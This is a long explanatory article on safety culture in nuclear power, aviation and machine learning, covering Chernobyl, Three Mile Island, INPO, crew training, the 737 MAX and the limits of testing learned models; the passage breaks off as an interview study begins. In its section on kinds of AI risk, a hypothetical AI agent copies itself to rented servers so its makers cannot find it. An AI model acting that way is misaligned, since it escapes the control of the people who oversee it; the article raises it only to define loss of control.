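# Safety Culture in Machine Learning and Researchers' Attitudes to Catastrophic Risk

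## What safety culture and catastrophic AI risk mean

Safety culture is the set of shared values, habits and arrangements that determine how much weight an organisation or profession gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. The term comes from nuclear power and has since spread to aviation, medicine, rail and oil. More recently, people have used it in debates about machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Almost everything now called artificial intelligence (AI) relies on machine learning. Some of the people who build these systems believe that AI could kill most of humanity or take away its control over the future. Others with the same degrees, and often the same employers, think the idea barely deserves discussion.

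### Where the term comes from

The fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test. Staff wanted to know whether, after a power failure, a turbine that was still slowing down could briefly drive the essential pumps until the diesel generators started. Electrical specialists, not nuclear ones, had written the plan, and the station's staff went ahead without formal approval from their own safety group. The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts. When the operators could not reach that level, they pulled almost all the control rods out of the core to keep the reactor running at 200 megawatts, and started the test anyway.

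Soviet experts gave their account of these events in Vienna that August. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote it up within a week in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report traced the accident to the "so-called 'human element'". It concluded that written procedures would not be enough and that power stations also needed "the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'", but it hardly explained the phrase.

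Five years later, INSAG's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined the term as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The IAEA has since added behaviour and institutions to the definition, a minor change. The definition describes an ideal, so an organisation either has safety culture or lacks it. People now commonly speak of strong and weak safety cultures, which makes it easier to compare professions.

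INSAG meant the term to cover structure as well as attitude, including who is responsible for safety and how much money and staff it gets. An operator who follows every procedure without thinking does not meet the standard. INSAG expected everybody to respond to the description by saying "this is what we do already". It therefore ended the document with questions for organisations to ask about themselves, reasoning that attitudes have visible effects even though they can't be seen directly.

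In 1992 the IAEA panel re-examined the Chernobyl accident with better information and shifted much of the blame away from the operators. Some of their supposed violations were not against any rule. The control rods had a design fault that could raise the reactor's power when the operators tried to shut it down. Engineers had noticed the fault at the Ignalina station in 1983, but nobody corrected it. Chernobyl's operators had also never learned the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. The panel still thought that the operators had acted badly, but it now found "deficient safety culture" throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated reactors.

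That widening matters for machine learning because few of its researchers work in anything like a control room. INSAG had already counted "the background community of science and engineering" and those who do the underlying research among the people on whom a plant's safety depends. This weakens a possible objection that a concept made for reactor crews doesn't apply to people who write papers.

A more serious worry is that the concept may be circular. INSAG found a bad safety culture when it looked back from a disaster, and anyone who does that will probably find one. The concept explains accidents only if an observer can detect the weakness beforehand.

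### Culture and climate

Researchers usually look for such signs with a questionnaire. Many of them call the result safety climate, meaning what the members of an organisation say about safety at one moment. "Climate" is the older word. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1980 paper by Zohar, six years before Chernobyl, and reports that scholars still dispute how the two ideas relate. Some treat climate as one component of culture. Others see culture as a matter for top management, which creates the conditions for a climate to form lower down. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), an article from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, usefully compares climate to a mood and culture to a personality.

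EUROCONTROL has its own questionnaire, which thirty-three European states have used. Its 48 questions fall under eight headings, including management's commitment to safety and the reporting of mistakes. Its makers call it a safety *culture* questionnaire, which suggests how loosely the terms are used. The answers need interpreting. When many respondents tick "neutral", they may not know the answer, the question may not fit their job, or they may prefer not to say. Some stay cautious even though the survey is anonymous. EUROCONTROL's assessors therefore hold confidential follow-up workshops to find out the reasons for the scores. The IAEA similarly advises organisations to infer their shared assumptions from how people behave as well as from the norms they express.

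A survey of AI researchers also measures safety climate at best, because it records what respondents tell a surveyor at one point in time. Safety culture includes what they do when a deadline conflicts with a safety check, and studying that requires other evidence, such as incident records, release decisions and staff accounts.

### Who counts as a machine learning researcher

"AI researcher" covers people with different jobs. University researchers, from professors to doctoral students, publish papers on methods, theory or applications, mostly with modest computing budgets. Company researchers do similar work with far more computing power and less freedom to publish. Product engineers turn models into products such as search engines and coding assistants. They rarely publish, so studies of the field rarely include them, although they decide much of how a system behaves in use. Safety specialists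 study how AI systems fail and how to keep them behaving as intended. They work in universities, companies, charities and government institutes. People move between these jobs, and some hold two at once.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. The largest, including NeurIPS and ICML, each accept thousands of papers a year after a review that takes a few months. Universities and companies give acceptance heavy weight when hiring. Most authors post a preprint, a version that no referee has approved, before their paper is accepted, and colleagues may be building on it the same week.

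Researchers commonly show that a method works by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. ImageNet, the best known of the 2010s, consists of labeled photographs; a program guesses the labels, and its score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks let researchers who do not know each other compare their work easily, and much of the field's sense of progress comes from rising scores.

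A handful of firms, known as frontier AI companies, now train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training such a model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, which universities cannot pay for. University authors mostly study smaller models or send questions to the companies' models from outside. The easiest people to survey are those whose names and addresses appear on conference papers, and most of them don't decide what a frontier company trains or when it releases the result. Applying findings about conference authors to those decision-makers therefore requires further argument.

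### Kinds of AI risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. For example, an AI system that balances the electricity supply of half a continent could fail during a cold spell and leave tens of millions of people without heat for weeks. Writers set the threshold at different levels (a thousand deaths, a million, a tenth of humanity), so an estimate of catastrophic risk means little unless the reader knows which threshold it uses.

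Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Such a loss could happen without anyone dying. For example, AI systems could run the armies, factories and courts while people live comfortably enough but can never again change how they are governed.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) might copy itself to rented servers in several countries, leaving the company that built it unable to find all the copies. Such an event might do very little damage. "Loss of control" describes how something goes wrong, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how bad the outcome is. The grid failure in the cold spell involves no loss of control because the engineers can switch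 the system off at any time, although the harm is already under way by the time they do.

In cases of misuse, the system does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help make a pathogen. Because misuse can be catastrophic, someone may rate catastrophic AI risk as high and still think loss of control is a fantasy. If a survey question does not separate the two risks, that person's answer will be mistaken for fear of loss of control.

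Everyday harms are a separate category. They are frequent and already happening, and they can be severe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses software that predicts where crime will occur. If the police already patrol certain districts too heavily, they make more arrests there, those arrests go into the data for the next version of the software, and the bias persists whatever the programmers do to the model. He also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a system that scored families for risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 of them of fraud. Many ran up large debts and had to sell their homes, and there were suicides.

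Dobbe uses the word "safety" to cover such cases. He treats safety as a property of the whole system of software, users and institutions, and he criticizes much "AI safety" research for looking only at the model. Two researchers can therefore both truthfully say they work on safety while studying almost entirely different subjects.

### Probability, priority and practice

People arguing about whether AI researchers take catastrophe seriously often conflate how likely the researchers think a disaster is, how high they rank it among their worries, and what they do about it at work. A researcher can think a disaster is likely but worry more about other things, or rank it as a top worry but do nothing about it at work.

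Marta, an invented researcher, works on speech recognition at a university. In a survey, she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 5 per cent. When asked which AI problems deserve the most attention, she ranks extinction sixth, well below surveillance and voice fraud, because those are happening now and she can think of something to do about them. She does nothing about extinction at work. Yet last spring she held back a voice-cloning tool for three months because her university required a fraud-risk check that she privately thought pointless.

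Marta is not being inconsistent. The 5 per cent is a belief about the world. Her ranking also reflects how certain the other problems are and how much difference her own effort could make. What she does at work depends on her grant, her skills and her university's rules as well, and the one real precaution she took owed nothing to her beliefs about extinction, or even to her beliefs about fraud. Rules of that kind are part of a safety culture, since they get precautions out of people whom nobody has persuaded. (INSAG would have called her compliance mechanical and asked for more.)

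Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. A high average probability of catastrophe in a survey does not show that anyone works differently because of it, and the size of a company's safety department is a poor guide to what its staff expect to happen.

The two ideas meet in INSAG's requirement that attention should match significance. Nuclear engineers argued over much of the change to their training and oversight after 1986, but they agreed that a reactor could explode. Machine learning researchers disagree about how significant the catastrophic risk is. A laboratory that spends nothing on preventing loss of control will seem reckless to someone who puts the chance of it at one in five, but not negligent to someone who regards it as science fiction. Part of any dispute over the field's safety culture is therefore a disagreement about probability, which a comparison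 with nuclear power cannot settle.

Machine learning researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from practically nil to more likely than not. The training they have in common cannot explain this disagreement. They take much the same courses in statistics and optimisation, read the same papers and can try out many of the same models, and they tend to agree fairly soon on whether one method beats another on a benchmark.

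## How nuclear power and aviation built their safety practices

Nuclear engineers and airline pilots also began with a poor understanding of how their machines would fail, and they learned from accidents. Over several decades, both industries made this learning routine. After an accident or a near miss, investigators independent of the operator work out what happened. Staff elsewhere confidentially report similar problems, engineers change the equipment or the procedure, and crews train on the change. In the meantime, an authority can ground the aircraft or shut down the reactor.

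The steps rarely happen in such a neat order. Nuclear power and aviation mostly took precautions after accidents, though a few other fields took them before any accident had happened. Abdulla, Schell and Schell (2020) observe in *Comparing the Evolution of Risk Culture in Radiation Oncology* that new rules tended to come in batches, after a disaster had made the public demand them. For example, a mid-air collision over India in 1996 sped up the installation of existing collision-avoidance equipment.

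### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as designed, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because of another instrument, the operators also thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped and nobody died.

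President Carter appointed a commission from outside the industry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It learned that the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months before the accident. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but their reactor was running at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the day of the accident.

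The accident led to redesigned control rooms and more demanding training. It also led the electricity companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its own members. INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the idea dated from April and May 1979, according to an NRC transcript. The companies acted partly out of self-interest, since another accident at any station could turn the public against all of them.

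INPO sends teams to each station to compare its work with standards that go beyond the law. The teams include engineers on loan from other companies. Members lent more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind in 2006, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that the team writes up each serious gap with its causes, and INPO works with the station to close it. When something goes wrong at one station, INPO sends the others a report with recommendations. Every six years, a panel of five, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decides whether to renew the accreditation of a company's training programmes.

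INPO's evaluations are confidential, which presumably makes people franker with the visiting team but also prevents the public from checking what the team found. If a company ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but a suspended company would have trouble buying insurance, and the industry's own insurer reads the evaluations. Unlike INPO, the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

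INPO reports large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, most plants had no such shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its former level. These are INPO's own figures. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was changing its rules over the same years. Companies also had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice, even if they cared little about safety, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million by Place's estimate.

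That bargain looks less secure with new reactor companies. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to a framework built around large reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to reduce its inspections, and its chair justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but companies can decline to take part.

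### Reporting and crew training in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood the clearance and descended to 1,800 feet, a height that applied only to a later stretch of the route. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

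United had recently begun to let its crews report safety problems anonymously, according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's newsletter. The pilots had reported a problem through this scheme, and United had warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting system for every airline, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that licenses them and can punish them. The space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names and publish the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

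Such reports are better for finding hazards than for counting them, since nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. More reports may even be a good sign. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a research summary, cites a 1996 study in which better-led nursing units reported more errors and their nurses were more open about mistakes.

Being open is harder in a cockpit, where the captain outranks everyone else. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had begun his take-off without clearance, and he dismissed his flight engineer's question about whether the other aircraft was out of the way. Abdulla and colleagues say the disaster encouraged standard radio wording and crew resource management, which trains pilots to share information and question each other's decisions.

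United's first crew resource management programme, in 1981, relied on psychological tests and on games that had little to do with flying. Pilots dismissed it as "charm school", according to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by the psychologists Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm. A version more specific to aviation followed a NASA workshop in 1986, and pilots complained about the jargon in that one too. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm proposed presenting the training as a set of ways to avoid errors and to catch those that crews still make. This approach acknowledges that good pilots make mistakes, which pilots probably find easier to accept than being taught how to behave. The evidence that the training prevents accidents is mostly indirect.

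Flying has become very safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a fatality risk of 0.11 per million sectors, or flights, for commercial jets in 2022. The airlines' association, which compiled the figure, weights each accident by the share of those on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half an accident. The risk is about one in nine million, which means that someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. The figure covers a single year, and accidents are so few that one bad crash can change it considerably. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from reporting, training or better engines.

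### Learning from other industries

Abdulla and colleagues looked for the effects of learning from other fields, a habit that researchers associate with a good safety culture. They compared aviation and nuclear power with radiation oncology, which treats cancer with radiation. Experts in each field named its most important documents on risk. The researchers took the ten most common word stems from the documents' abstracts, used them to search a large database of scholarly work, and found 2,045 relevant articles from 1984 to 2017.

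They then measured bibliographic coupling, in which two articles are coupled if they cite at least one source in common. Suppose a matrix A has a row for each article and a column for each reference, with a 1 where the article cites the reference and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying A by its transpose gives a matrix whose entries are the number of references each pair of articles shares.

Articles on aviation and nuclear power formed one intermingled cluster, and those on radiation oncology formed another. About 34 per cent of the aviation articles and 25 per cent of the nuclear ones referred to risk research in the other fields, compared with 11.4 per cent of the 977 articles on radiation oncology. The radiation oncology articles that did so mostly referred to aviation, although radiation oncology's technology is arguably closer to that of nuclear power.

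Abdulla and colleagues conclude that radiation oncology has a poor risk culture, but citations are weak evidence for this. Researchers on aviation risk and nuclear risk publish in the same journals, so they might well cite each other even if pilots and reactor operators never changed their habits. The article's accident figures don't settle the question either, because they compare the two industries with all of medicine rather than radiation oncology alone. The comparison of institutions is more persuasive, because radiation oncology had no overarching regulator and no compulsory training or staffing protocols.

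The word counts are also a warning against judging a field by its vocabulary. The stem "cultur" appeared 1,813 times in the radiation oncology literature and 44 times in the nuclear literature. (Some of the 1,813 may be cell cultures.)

### High reliability and normal accidents

In the mid-1980s researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she started the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They came to call their subjects high-reliability organisations. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five attributes that such organisations share:

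- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat any lapse as a sign of the health of the whole system. When a sailor reported a lost tool, which meant grounding every aircraft, his superiors commended him.
- Reluctance to simplify. People with different experience question the obvious explanation, as INPO's visiting engineers do when they look at another company's control room.
- Sensitivity to operations. Somebody always has a current picture of the whole situation. Navy crews call this "having the bubble" and hand it over carefully when the watch changes.
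- Commitment to resilience. The organisation prepares for surprises that it has failed to prevent. An aircraft carrier keeps several ways to delay or divert an aircraft that cannot land.
- Deference to expertise, which the 1999 paper called "underspecification of structures". Decisions pass to whoever knows most at that moment, so even the lowest-ranking seaman on a carrier can abort a landing.

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island. In his normal accident theory, a system is interactively complex if its parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads faster than anyone can understand it. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will occasionally combine into a disaster, however conscientious the staff. Backup equipment can make things worse, because it adds parts that may interact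 and encourages people to take risks.

The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control were also complex and tightly coupled, yet hardly ever had serious accidents. People with the right habits could evidently compensate for these properties.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's normal accident theory and the opposing high reliability theory both misdescribed the technologies they discussed. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, but airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Refineries and mines, which he rated as less complex or less tightly coupled, have had far worse safety records. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept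 aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

The seaman's authority to abort a landing also depends on his surroundings. Aborting is almost always safe over open sea, but a pilot who aborts at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. The Berkeley group also watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. It chose its organisations because their records were good, so it may have missed others that had the same habits and still had accidents.

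Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. A fairer test would compare only systems capable of similar harm, and engineers would rate the complexity of each design without seeing its accident record. If Perrow is right, designs rated more complex should have more serious accidents, and how well a plant is run should make little difference. If the Berkeley group is right, accident records should vary widely among plants of the same design, and observers who rated the plants' habits beforehand should be able to predict which ones do better.

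Nuclear power has had too few serious accidents for such a test. Near misses are more common but harder to interpret. Leveson and colleagues point out that Scott Sagan's history of close calls with nuclear weapons can be read as evidence of luck or of good safeguards. Their objection to copying the five attributes seems more useful in practice. The Berkeley researchers found these attributes where the technology was stable and people understood it almost completely, and few industries under pressure to innovate meet those conditions.

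### Relapses

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings that had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on returning shuttles since 1981. In her history of the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until a fault that the design did not allow for had become routine maintenance. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. Leveson and colleagues note that managers trusted the second O-ring in each joint to hold if the first one failed, but both failed together in the cold.

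On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA was trying to increase the number of flights each year, and its managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers, who could object but had no authority to stop the launch. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Contractors usually had to prove that a launch was safe, but in effect these engineers had to prove that it was dangerous, and they had too little data to do so.

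NASA was still under schedule pressure in 2003, when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Before the accident, it had given shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

Nuclear power also had a relapse, at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture, although its own teams had been evaluating the plant for some twenty years. In autumn 2001 the NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until February 2002.

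Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus, and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a false reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened in Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. As in 1974, there had been a near miss. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had experienced the fault on the same aircraft and survived, but their written report omitted much of what had happened.

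A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond to the fault within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

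The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt potentially undue pressure. The people responsible for objecting depended for their careers on the company whose schedule they might delay. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. Its own analysis that December suggested there might be about fifteen more crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after China and Europe had already done so.

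*Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) lists three reasons why organisations disregard warnings: blind spots, denial of risk and structural obstacles to the flow of information. The Challenger and 737 MAX disasters involved at least the last two. NASA and Boeing both knew about safety engineering, and both had employees who had noticed the problem.

### Features to compare

An outsider can check the following features in any field, at least roughly, without asking anyone how much they care about safety:

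- Reporting: whether staff can report mistakes and near misses to somebody who has no power to punish them, and whether the lessons reach competitors.
- Investigation by people who do not work for the operator or its regulator, and who publish what they find.
- An independent authority that can stop operations. It should have used this power at least once when doing so was expensive, and the operator should have to show that continuing is safe.
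- Worst-case analysis, written down before the system goes into use, with its assumptions about human behaviour tested on actual people.
- Training in which crews rehearse rare emergencies and juniors practise contradicting their seniors.
- Protection for those who speak up, in law or in their contracts. What became of the last few people who objected is better evidence than the wording of the policy.

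## How machine learning research differs from safety-critical engineering

An engineer who certifies flight software and a researcher who trains image classifiers can look at the same test result and disagree about whether it is any good. The committee behind the 2025 National Academies report, the source of the airline figure above, made this its main finding. The two professions have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact. The committee studied learned components in machines that act on the physical world, such as vehicles, hospital robots and the power grid. It left out chatbots, and it described the field as it stood at the end of 2024. (Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on catastrophic AI risk, supported the National Academies study.)

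### Average and worst cases

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports on a webinar where two members of the committee explained the contrast. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy. Safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake could mean hitting a pedestrian.

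Suppose a car maker tests two vision models on 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are hazardous, such as a child stepping out between parked vans. Model A gets every ordinary scene right and every hazardous one wrong, while Model B gets 98 per cent of each kind right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,900 ordinary scenes | 0 | 198 |
| Errors in 100 hazardous scenes | 100 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 98% |

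Suppose model A makes 100 errors, all in hazardous scenes, and model B makes 200, only 2 of them in hazardous scenes. A scores better on a benchmark because it makes fewer errors, but a safety engineer would choose B because its errors do less harm. If an error in a hazardous scene does *k* times as much harm as an error in an ordinary one, A's total harm is 100*k* and B's is 198 + 2*k*, so B is better once *k* exceeds about 2. In traffic, *k* might be in the thousands, since failing to brake for a child can kill the child, while braking for a shadow annoys the passengers.

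More generally, the expected harm is the sum over all scenarios of *p* × *e* × *c*, where *p* is how often the scenario occurs, *e* is the model's error rate in it and *c* is the harm an error causes. Overall accuracy leaves out *c* and depends on *p*, which can change after the test. If the car drives past a school where 5 per cent of scenes are hazardous, A's accuracy drops to 95 per cent and B's stays at 98.

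Model A is an extreme case, but ordinary training pushes models in the same direction. A learning algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its average error over the training examples. A type of case that makes up 1 per cent of the examples can add at most one percentage point to the error rate, so getting the common cases right reduces the average error more. The algorithm also picks up accidental clues. The National Academies committee mentions a program for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as evidence of a bear. Such a program can score well as long as the test photographs come from the same places as the training photographs. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a rural one because the patients are different.

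Researchers can give errors in dangerous scenarios more weight instead of minimising the average error. The committee recommends listing scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Somebody then has to decide how bad each error would be, which is hard for a researcher who has downloaded a ready-made set of photographs and has no particular product in mind.

### Narrow domains and general models

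The committee's chair, the engineer George Pappas, also said at the same webinar that safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system may operate until they can make it safe enough there, while machine learning researchers want a model that "generalizes across all environments". For example, a car maker might let a car drive itself only on dry motorways in daylight. Its engineers can then list the conditions the car will meet and test it in each.

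No list of operating conditions exists for a large language model, because its developers train it on an enormous range of text and its users can ask it anything. There are good reasons to prefer generality. A model that works in many places is more useful, and the committee thought this versatility might even help where conditions vary a lot. But a safety engineer who doesn't know where a system will operate can't say which tests would be enough.

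Restricting the domain doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the system has to notice when it has left its domain. A car that isn't allowed to drive in fog needs a way to detect fog, and if the detector is another learned model, it will make mistakes too. Detecting unfamiliar objects is harder still. Engineers who collect pictures of unfamiliar objects usually want to train the system on them, and then the objects are no longer unfamiliar. The committee's estimates of a novelty detector's error rate therefore assume that future surprises will resemble the known ones, and nobody can test this assumption before the system goes into use.

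### How much testing can prove

The National Academies report gives 97.0 per cent as the best accuracy on ImageNet, and an error rate of one in a billion as a common requirement for a safety-critical system. The 3 per cent error rate on ImageNet is thirty million times the required rate. The comparison is rough, because safety standards often count failures per hour and benchmarks count them per picture. Many ImageNet errors, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another, would also be harmless. Still, no plausible conversion would eliminate a gap that large, and testing could not show that a system met the one-in-a-billion requirement.

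Suppose each trial of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs enough clean trials that they would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening if the rate were really *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which for small *p* is about 3/*p*. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, she needs about 300 trials without a failure. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, she needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one system. If the system fails once during the test, she needs about 4.7 billion hours in total.

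Running many copies at once shortens the wait. A million cars driving day and night would complete three billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to the software version the cars were running, so retraining the model would strictly mean starting again. The hours would not be independent, because cars in one city meet the same snowstorm. The public would also be sharing the road with the cars before anybody knew whether they were safe. Simulation avoids that danger, but its scenes may differ from real ones, and its makers can include only the hazards they have thought of.

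### What older fields use besides testing

Aircraft makers argue that a new design is safe by analyzing it as well as testing it, because tests alone would take 340,000 years of flying. Engineers write down what each part must do, work out how it could fail and what the consequences would be, and add safeguards. For example, three independent channels that each fail in one hour out of a thousand will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can confirm each channel's failure rate in a few thousand hours of testing.

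The calculation is valid only if the three channels fail independently. If a common cause, such as a power fault, disables all three once in 100,000 hours, the whole system fails at least that often, however reliable each channel is. The two O-rings that failed together on Challenger are an example.

The developer then sets out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of a safety case for a delivery robot might claim that the robot stops before it hits anybody, and support this with brake tests, the measured error rate of its pedestrian detector and a speed limit. An auditor can challenge each step, but Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* (2024) points out that auditors can be too easily satisfied and that readers may mistake the document for a proof.

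Engineers have trouble making this kind of argument about a learned model. A relief valve has a written specification that gives the pressure at which it must open. Nobody can write down in pixels what counts as a pedestrian, so the training examples have to serve as the specification, and they cannot cover every scene.

Engineers also cannot list a neural network's parts and their typical faults, as they can for a machine with valves that stick, leak or break at rates known from maintenance records. A network is a mass of numbers whose individual roles are hard to work out. Its mistakes can be bizarre. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for people to see, and the AlexNet network classified it as an ostrich.

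Repair is uncertain for the same reason. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026) claims that nobody can fix an individual bug in an AI system, because nobody knows where in the network the error arose. It concludes that only statistical analysis can settle whether such a system is good enough for a particular use. The claim about bugs is a little too strong, because developers can add the failed example to the training data and retrain, and the National Academies committee wants them to do this continually. But retraining may change other answers, so they have to test the whole model again.

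A mathematical proof would make up for much of this. Researchers have mostly tried to prove that small changes to a picture *x* leave the model's answer *f*(*x*) unchanged:

for every *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *d* measures the difference between two pictures and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. The National Academies committee reported that proof methods worked on small networks and tiny pictures but were "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision models of the time. It did not think they were feasible for large language models. Even a successful proof would leave out much of what matters on a road, such as fog, which changes every pixel and can make the difference larger than *ε*.

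Kästner adds that all this effort goes into reliability, which is different from safety. He borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the higher pressure causes more damage. A relief valve can make a tank with thinner walls safer. He reports that people on many projects discuss how robust their model is but hardly consider the system around it. He advises assuming that the model will make mistakes and designing the rest of the system so that they do little harm. For example, a delivery robot that moves at walking pace can be safe with a worse pedestrian detector than one that moves at thirty kilometres an hour would need.

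### What practitioners made of two older methods

Engineers may have rushed to put learned components into dangerous machines before they knew how to check them. The amount of research on the problem doesn't settle whether they did. Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023) surveyed AI in industry and transport and found many works on the problem, but called the literature "vast and fragmented". Safety papers also have little effect if the people who build the models don't read them.

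For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. They asked how the practitioners managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and what they thought of two methods from safety engineering. The example used here for both methods is a hypothetical program that reads chest scans and tells radiologists which ones they can skip.

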